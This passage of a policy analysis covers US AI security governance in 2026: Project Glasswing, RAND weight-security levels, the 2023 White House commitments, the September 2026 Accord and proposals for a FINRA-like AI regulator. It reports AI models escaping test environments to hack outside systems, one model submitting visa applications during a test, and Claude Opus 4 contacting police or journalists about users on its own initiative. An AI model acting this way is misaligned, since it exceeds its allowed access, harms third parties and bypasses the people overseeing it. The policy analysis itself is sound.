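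The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, and Gold Eagle fits that description.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had begun to choose its own trusted partners two months before the order. In April 2026, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that selected organizations would get Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. This was meant to give defenders a head start before models with similar abilities became common.

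The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic said they were responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on. CRN reported in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’* that Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". Partners used the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems, for example by testing finished programs without the source code or trying to break into a network as an attacker would.

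By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Repairs went much more slowly. In a separate search of open-source software, which anyone may use and small teams often maintain, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, partly because they were receiving so many poor bug reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic now describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck in cybersecurity.

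Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws have patches and that Anthropic asks people to trust it instead of releasing details. The first complaint is serious because a known but unpatched flaw is still open to anyone who finds it independently, and Egan and colleagues observe that cheaper, foreign or open-weight models soon gain the abilities of frontier models. Defenders benefit from their head start only if the flaws are patched before then. The second complaint is partly unfair, because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But Anthropic could let an independent auditor inspect a sample, or publish how many flaws each kind of partner had fixed, without revealing much that attackers could use.

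At first, Anthropic left out nearly everyone else, including most of the organizations that buy and run software. There seems to be no public record of who was refused access. Exclusion mattered less for some than for others, since a small hospital that runs Microsoft's software is safer when Microsoft repairs it, even if nobody at the hospital has used Mythos. But the hospital gets no such help with a badly configured network or a program written by a local contractor. The June order addresses this by directing Homeland Security to make defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get.

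On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic said it would offer Mythos to 150 more organizations. In October 2026 it introduced a program with three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and it moved the Glasswing partners into one of those levels. Letting teams apply is fairer than choosing them without applications, but Anthropic still judges the applications, and early access may be commercially valuable to those who get it.

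Under the June order, the government would help choose these partners. Officials may know better than Anthropic which power company a foreign state has been probing, but they may also have favorites. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's involvement could make it possible to punish companies in conflict with the administration. The objection applies to some degree to both labs and agencies, since neither have published rules that would let a rejected applicant see why it was turned down.

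### Protecting model weights

Restricting access to a model does little good if somebody steals its weights, because safeguards and monitoring on the company's side don't work on the stolen copy. To run the copy, the thief needs only computing power and some knowledge of the model's basic structure, which may be possible to work out from the weights.

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from frontier labs, about what protection would require. It then set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The table shows a small sample of the measures, and each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

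| Security level | Attackers | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through a restricted interface |
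| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

RAND says a system at one of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers that level covers, but it is more cautious about SL5, where a system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels and disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore best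 read as informed estimates, with wide uncertainty at SL4 and SL5.

Gekker and colleagues roughly estimate that a lab could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two or three with its own money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active government support. This is partly because governments have powers that companies lack. A government can run secure sites with legal protection for secrets, and its counterintelligence officers can look for foreign agents. Its hackers can also test a lab's defenses by attacking them with techniques that private testers have never seen.

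An ordinary employer's background check covers criminal records and past jobs. Investigators for a government security clearance also examine a person's debts and foreign contacts, and lying to them can have legal consequences. Gekker and colleagues mention a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Koreans who used stolen identities to get computer jobs at American companies. Clearance investigators might not have caught all of these people, but they would have asked more of the right questions.

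The other reason is money. Each further layer of security costs the lab more, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. A lab that paid for all of this security would be at a disadvantage to competitors that didn't. Gekker and colleagues suggest subsidies, shared secure data centers and government purchases tied to a lab's security level. They would also let governments mandate costly protections where necessary, so the partnership they describe would not always be voluntary.

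The experts ranked partnerships sixth by importance, but partnerships didn't make the list of the ten most cost-effective priorities. Information sharing came sixth on that list, and government background checks came tenth. "Cost" here includes the difficulty of coordinating people, and work that others are already doing also scores lower. Partnerships probably do worse on this list because experts think they matter but expect them to be hard. Only 14 people scored importance and seven others judged difficulty, so small differences in rank mean little.

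Labs and officials have begun to plan for SL5 together anyway. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard, written for a nonprofit task force founded in March 2025. Its acknowledged contributors include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The standard is meant to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would keep model weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections, and physically limit how much data can leave the enclaves. That limit would prevent a thief who got past every other defense from copying a huge file quickly.

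The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. That is sooner than the five-year minimum Gekker and colleagues give, but on either timeline a lab that waits for a theft before starting will be much too late. In the task force's draft, Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether private vetting of staff can ever be good enough without government help. They also say that current commercial AI chips lack some of the protections they want, and that chipmakers need years to add them.

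### Sharing between companies

Labs could also warn one another, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Gekker and colleagues credit it with some coordination among leading companies but find gaps in who takes part, how deeply it deals with security, and how regularly members exchange operational details. As a result, when one lab discovers an attack or failure, the others often do not learn of it until it happens to them.

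A lab may keep quiet about a break-in because reporting it would reveal something about its systems to competitors and might give a customer grounds to sue. AI also changes so quickly that a warning may be useless after a few months, which leaves little time for lawyers to clear it. Gekker and colleagues recommend a dedicated center modeled on the ISACs in finance and energy. Egan and colleagues want AI companies to have seats in the administration's planned AI center. Both ideas are sensible, though an ISAC can't make its members report anything.

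### Obstacles to voluntary sharing

Egan and colleagues found in November 2025 that voluntary arrangements had worked so far but were already having problems. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave government testers early access to their main models. Google and xAI had also made commitments, but it was unclear how much they shared with the government, and the documents they published with Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 didn't mention sharing information with it. Both companies signed agreements in May 2026, which partly addresses this concern, but it is still unclear from the signing alone how much either one shares.

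Companies' incentives to keep quiet are a harder problem to fix. Anthropic drew criticism in 2025 after disclosing that Claude Opus 4, when prompts encouraged it to take initiative, would often try to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists. Other researchers then found that several competing models sometimes did the same. Anthropic had looked for the problem and published it, yet it fared worse than companies that had kept quiet. Egan and colleagues also mention a frontier developer whose lawyers reportedly advised it not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and similar dangers, because the results might expose it to lawsuits or regulation. If that report is accurate, fear of liability discouraged the tests that officials most wanted.

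There is still a good case for keeping the sharing voluntary. Officials and labs can agree on a new test in weeks, while a federal regulation typically takes two or three years. The length of the software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days it took to write the AI Action Plan. Testers also depend on cooperation that is hard to specify in a rule. An engineer who wants the test to succeed will explain how the model works and fix the testers' access when it breaks, but an engineer who is only complying may not. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported voluntary sharing in their comments on the Action Plan. They had an interest in saying so, but the argument about speed is still right.

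CAISI's ability to change its tests quickly is a better argument for starting with voluntary tests than for relying on them forever. A rule could require access to a model and leave the choice of tests to CAISI, which could then change them as quickly as it does now. Egan and colleagues take roughly this view. They would keep the present system while the White House prepared a plan for compulsory testing and reporting in case companies stopped cooperating. One possible tool is the Defense Production Act, which the government used for 17 industry assessments between 2018 and 2024. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from AI developers, and critics objected that he was stretching a defense law to regulate a peacetime industry. The act had lapsed when Egan and colleagues wrote, and Congress had not renewed it.

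They also suggest two measures to improve voluntary sharing. Congress could protect employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken, since general whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct. The government could explore liability protection for companies that share information, like the protection in the 2015 cybersecurity law. A lab's lawyers would then have less reason to advise against testing its models for biological weapons risks.

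## What have companies promised the White House, and can anyone enforce it?

AI companies have made two sets of safety promises to the White House, the first in 2023 under President Biden and the second in September 2026 under President Trump. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a penalty for breaking a promise. Researchers have checked how the companies acted on the 2023 promises.

### The commitments of 2023

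Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have both their own staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and with one another
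- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognize audio and images made by AI
- publish what their models can do, where they fall short and how they performed in safety tests
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer

The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel the commitments.

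Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect disloyal employees. They scored all 16 companies on each question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

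The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did through their testing agreements. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every danger named in the commitments. No company got credit for helping citizens understand the technology. All 16 published what their models can do, which also helps market the models.

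A zero in this study means the researchers found no public proof, so some companies may have kept their promises quietly. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and labs have good reasons not to describe their defenses in detail. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had publicly satisfied each question about weights, so the others could probably have said more. Some scores are also generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labeling audio and images. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

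The 53% could therefore be too low or too high. The study also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without making any. Its more useful finding is that nobody had arranged to check whether companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, fit the kind of company that signs them, and let the public verify the results. To allow this, each company could report its progress six months after signing.

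### Models that got out of their tests

By the summer of 2026, some labs' models had reached systems they were not supposed to touch, which was a more pressing problem than unpublished paperwork. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a test in which a model got beyond its environment.

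Labs test a model's hacking ability by giving it targets inside an environment that is supposed to be sealed off. If the seal is poor, the safety test can itself cause harm. The testers may find out late, because the model is doing roughly what they asked, but to the wrong computers.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 29 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people at OpenAI saw the danger but could not get their superiors to act. On the day it was published, OpenAI's president was at the White House to sign the Accord.

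### The Accord of September 29, 2026

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta and one of the executives who would have to keep the promise, wrote its first draft. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor and Politico, reports that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg discussed it with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a text before the executives' lunch with Trump the following week. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

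Besides Trump and Zuckerberg, the signatories were Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names several guests who attended the meeting without signing: Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. It is odd that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, because both had signed in 2023 and scored well above average in the study.

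The Accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models for four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
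2. **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the system and makes sure that the company fixes what is wrong. It receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

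The board committee is probably the best idea in the Accord. If the auditors report to directors, a chief executive can't easily bury a bad finding, as the Times report suggests happened with the warnings at OpenAI. But the Accord doesn't define "independent". At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he can choose the directors who would sit on the committee.

The Accord also leaves out details that the external audit depends on. Business Standard notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the Accord has no rule against replacing one who finds too many problems. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended". The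 company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could honestly approve weak controls because they worked as designed.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those meetings could fill this gap, though competition law may limit how closely rivals can coordinate. The companies did not promise to publish the audits or give them to the government. The four layers also do not cover the theft of model weights, the area in which companies could demonstrate the least in 2023.

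| | 2023 commitments | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | 16 companies | Six companies |
| Who wrote the standard? | The Biden White House set out the commitments in a three-page document | Zuckerberg drafted it with help from Huang and officials; the companies will work out the details |
| Who checks compliance? | Nobody in particular | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee |
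| What follows a breach? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |
| What does the public see? | Reports on what models can do and how they performed in safety tests | No promise to publish |

The Accord provides for better checking than the 2023 commitments but is less open. Outsiders could at least try to score how well companies kept the 2023 commitments, using information available online. Under the Accord, the most important evidence would be an audit report that only the company's directors and staff might read.

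### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said at the White House that he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Hindustan Times, the reported charter names three vice chairs:

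- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The charter lists two outside participants, former AI czar David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump wants the force to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. None of these groups has a seat among the leaders.

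The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day clock and makes its report to Trump due around mid-February 2027. The report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible harm from too much regulation. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force will also commission a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account that Bloomberg obtained, the force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

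Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require such reports, as some state laws already do. For now the force relies on stern warnings. After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, the force's leaders told all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

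This warning is strange in a voluntary system, because the leaders did not explain what they would do to a company that was slow to report. Some of them do have other powers. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies, and the Pentagon is a large customer, so a lab might well decide to respond when these officials call. But a threat that depends on an official's other job is hard for companies to predict and for outsiders to see, and it may end when that official leaves.

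### The milestones of December 3, 2026

The Accord had no timetable until members of the force met representatives of the six companies on December 3. CNA (2026), carrying a Reuters report of the White House's statement, lists these dates:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
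| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place, to monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and keep them from accessing systems unexpectedly |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

Alignment here means how far a model's behavior matches what its developers want.

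The dates are a real improvement, because a promise without a deadline is nearly impossible to break. A company that has not hired an auditor by New Year's Day will clearly have missed its deadline. But the promises themselves are still weak. By the end of December, the companies need only announce a process for internal controls, and they only "aim" to have the board committee meet in January. The order is also a little awkward, since an auditor could start work a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against.

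Several of these steps may require very little new work from the companies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that many AI developers already have internal safety teams. A company could probably meet the first milestone by renaming an existing team. The external auditor and the board committee would be a bigger change. Outsiders could also confirm these parts most easily, if the companies named the people involved.

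### Broken promises as deception

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), safety advocates replied that this isn't the same as enforceable. The Accord creates no new legal duty, but a company that makes a public promise takes on some legal risk, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan, the Washington director of the IAPP, an association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, argues in *A view from DC* that the FTC can enforce the Accord's commitments on this basis.

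The FTC's test dates from a 1983 policy statement. According to National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle*, the agency looks for a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It must also be material, roughly meaning that it could affect what the consumer buys or uses. Half-truths and implied claims can count as well as outright lies.

Suppose that one of the six companies never hires an auditor but goes on selling its chatbot as a product of the Accord's safeguards. The FTC would have to show three things:

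1. **The company made a claim.** This is easy. The Accord ends with the words "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it, and an executive of each company signed.
2. **The claim was likely to mislead.** This is also fairly easy if there is no auditor at all. It would be much harder if the company had hired a weak one, or if the dispute were about whether its controls were "robust", because the Accord doesn't define that word.
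3. **The claim mattered to consumers.** The company might answer that nobody chooses a chatbot because of a board committee. But the Accord itself speaks of building trust with customers, and Zuckerberg wrote afterward that it "should give people more confidence" in the labs' technology. A company can't easily advertise a promise as a reason for confidence and later call it irrelevant.

Later statements may get a company into more trouble than the Accord itself. A promise about the future can fail for innocent reasons, and the FTC might struggle to prove that the company never meant to keep it. But if the company falsely announces in February that an auditor has approved its controls, the case is simple. The December milestones will probably lead to more announcements, each a claim that the FTC could check against the facts.

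The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can order the company to stop, often through a settlement known as a consent order, which may also require the company to keep records or submit to outside assessments for years. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek civil penalties. A promise under the Accord could therefore become binding, but the company would generally face a fine only after an investigation, an order and a second offense. Frontier models change every few months, so the model that started the case might be obsolete before the company paid a penalty.

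Deception law is also a poor fit for some of the worst dangers, because it protects people who were misled, such as a customer who relied on a false safety claim. If a runaway agent hacks a hospital, the hospital may never have bought anything from the lab or read its promises. The FTC can separately act against unfair practices that cause substantial injury consumers can't reasonably avoid. That power fits such cases somewhat better, and it doesn't depend on the Accord.

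This approach also gives companies a reason to promise less. Microsoft and Amazon can't be accused of breaking an agreement they didn't sign. A signatory's lawyers will prefer "aim to" over "will", and a company that finds the Accord inconvenient can announce that it is leaving. The FTC could not make it stay, though it could still pursue the company over what it said while it was a member.

Whether the FTC would bring a case is partly a political question. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the agency to review its investigations and orders to keep them from unduly burdening AI innovation. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. But Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the FTC has retreated mainly from cases about what an AI product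 could be used for, and still pursues companies for false statements about their products. A lie about an audit would be closer to the cases the FTC still brings.

Ferguson has also become less patient with the labs since the Hugging Face attack. At a Reuters event on September 25, he argued that a company is responsible for what its agents do, as it would be for any other tool. Press reports the following week confirmed that the FTC had opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly concerns controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. It is better evidence of willingness to act than any speech, though it may end without a case.

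Ferguson now has two roles that may conflict. As vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, he helps lead a body that needs the signatories' cooperation, and as head of the FTC, he may have to take them to court. He could use the threat of a lawsuit to make the voluntary system work better, or he could decide not to bring a case that would make the president's agreement look bad, and the public might never learn why.

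Others besides the FTC could enforce these promises. Crowell & Moring lists state attorneys general, the SEC, private plaintiffs and foreign regulators among those investigating AI companies more aggressively. State attorneys general may matter most if the FTC is reluctant to act, because states have their own consumer protection laws and can enforce them without federal permission.

### The argument over self-policing

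Trump defends the Accord by saying that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" and that restrictions would stifle a technology in which the United States leads China. According to Associated Press' *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), he also told reporters that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that", so he does not claim that self-policing is enough by itself.

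Ferguson is right, as he has said repeatedly, that consumer protection and product liability law apply to AI companies, but it is less certain that criminal law does. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in late September that the laws against hacking are poorly suited to autonomous agents. The main federal statute applies to a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorization, and an engineer whose agent got out of a test may not have intended that. The incidents that led to the Accord would therefore be among the hardest for the FBI to turn into a prosecution.

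Huang argued at the White House that safety and innovation do not conflict because "safety is how trust is earned". This is partly right, since a lab whose agents hack its customers will lose them. In the 2023 study, every company described its models' abilities, which buyers want to know about, but most had no public evidence of guarding the weights, which buyers rarely ask about. Concern for reputation probably works well for dangers that buyers can see and badly for the rest, though this is a reasonable guess and not a firm result because the study relied on public documents.

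A better defense of voluntary promises is that they let companies try different methods before anyone writes one into law. Nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier model looks like, and a statute written today might require the wrong kind. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept. Amodei used the same phrase, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying that the way to address the risks "is still under discussion". The Accord also allows that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Sacks seemed more satisfied and said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

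If the Accord is an experiment, though, somebody has to collect the results. Legislators would learn very little about which method works if six companies used six different auditors and no findings were published. Anyone who defends the Accord as an experiment should therefore also want the companies to publish much more than they have promised.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, rejects the approach altogether. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asks Congress to act. This is too strong a description of the 2023 commitments, since the four best companies could document more than 70% of what they had promised. Her criticism fits the lowest-scoring companies better, because they faced no consequences.

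Democratic lawmakers have criticized the Super Intelligence Force. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. A new administration ended the AI Safety and Security Board after about nine months, which supports her criticism. Trump could dissolve the force at any time, and his successor will have no obligation to keep it. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. The companies could answer much of that question by naming their auditors and committee members and publishing a summary of each audit. If they followed the six-month schedule that Wang and colleagues recommend, the first reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

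## Could an industry-funded body supervised by government do the job?

The Accord lets each company choose its own auditor and sets no penalty for a breach. A self-regulatory organization could fix both problems. It is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision, and one has long overseen American brokerage firms. In the summer of 2026, Google and a co-founder of its AI lab both backed something similar for frontier AI, and the treasury secretary reportedly did too.

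### How FINRA regulates brokers

The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a nonprofit that writes rules for brokerage firms, examines the firms, and enforces both its own rules and federal securities law. The SEC oversees it. A firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to join, so it can't escape a rule by resigning, as a member of a trade association could.

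Members pay for the work through fees. FINRA also collects fines, but it accounts for them separately from its operating budget and restricts how it may spend them (FINRA, 2026). This is sensible, because a regulator that paid its staff out of fines would have a reason to impose more. The board has 22 to 25 governors, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Ten seats are for the industry, one is for FINRA's chief executive, and the rest are for members of the public.

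To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for public comment. In January 2026, for example, the Federal Register (2026) carried a proposal to amend two of FINRA's rules on raising capital. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, objected to another proposal, telling the SEC that it would create "an enormous blind spot" in how firms supervise their brokers. A major rule takes effect only if the SEC approves it.

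A firm that FINRA disciplines can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* reports that in November 2024 three federal judges blocked FINRA from expelling a firm because the SEC had not reviewed the decision. Expulsion would in effect have barred the firm from the securities business, a lot of power for a private body to use alone.

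### How well it worked for the power grid

The power grid is a closer comparison for AI security than investor protection is. A cheated investor can sometimes get the money back, but a grid failure can kill people before anyone has time to appeal. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the companies that run the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC.

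NERC's standards were voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint U.S.-Canadian task force found that companies had violated several of the standards. In 2005, Congress passed a law that made such standards mandatory, with penalties for violations. North America had no cascading blackout of that size in the next twenty years, though better equipment and luck may be part of the reason.

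Compulsory standards don't protect against dangers they don't cover. In February 2011 cold weather shut down power plants in Texas, and staff at FERC and NERC recommended that plant owners prepare better for winter. NERC then issued voluntary guidance. Ten years later a worse storm froze plants and gas supplies again, millions of Texans lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC approved the first binding standards for cold weather that August.

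FERC could have acted earlier, but its powers are limited. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter but can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC, by contrast, can rewrite FINRA's rules itself. Anyone designing a similar body for AI would want its supervisor to be able both to order new standards and to rewrite the rules, since nobody may have written a test for the next serious danger from AI.

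### Google, Hassabis and the Treasury

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 25, 2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, with a board of independent directors and industry representatives. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. The FARO could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold security clearances. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model, defined as one trained with at least 10^26 operations until experts devise a better test based on what a model can do.

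The plan is weakest on audits. Until the FARO had standards of its own, each lab would publish a safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check whether the lab had followed it. The lab could fix problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. As with the Accord, a company could pass by following a weak framework. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, also calls the audits voluntary. Kent Walker is Google's president of global affairs, so he presumably chose the word deliberately.

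Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published a bolder plan on July 14. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants the United States to create a standards body that would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are open.
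2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. After release, the developer and the body work together on any critical weaknesses.
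5. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

Industry would probably provide most of the money, and the body would need a lot of it to pay for top engineers and large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should be in the majority and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). Neither point is in the essay. The labs would help write the first tests, but the body would later develop its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

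The move from voluntary to compulsory testing has no date, and the essay doesn't specify who would decide that the tests were good enough. A lab whose models did badly would have an incentive to argue that the tests weren't robust yet. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar complaint. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as wanting "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, along with independent audits. Kahn also lists executives who praised the plan, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Support from so many rivals may mean that the plan is sensible, or that its voluntary stage requires little of them.

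Within days, Bloomberg reported that the government was considering its own version. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Eastland and Cook write in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies tired of improvised government decisions. It would give both industries a larger part in setting standards. The report left open who would pay, what tests the regulator would use and what the SEC would do.

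### The labs' plan to go ahead alone

None of the three plans seems to have produced a supervised body by early December 2026. By late September the partnership with the government had stalled. The White House had told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find agreement within the industry before it would get involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays a report by The Information. Any large company could then hold up the plan by objecting. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thought each company should be responsible for its own products. The Accord, which he drafted, is much closer to this view than to Hassabis's.

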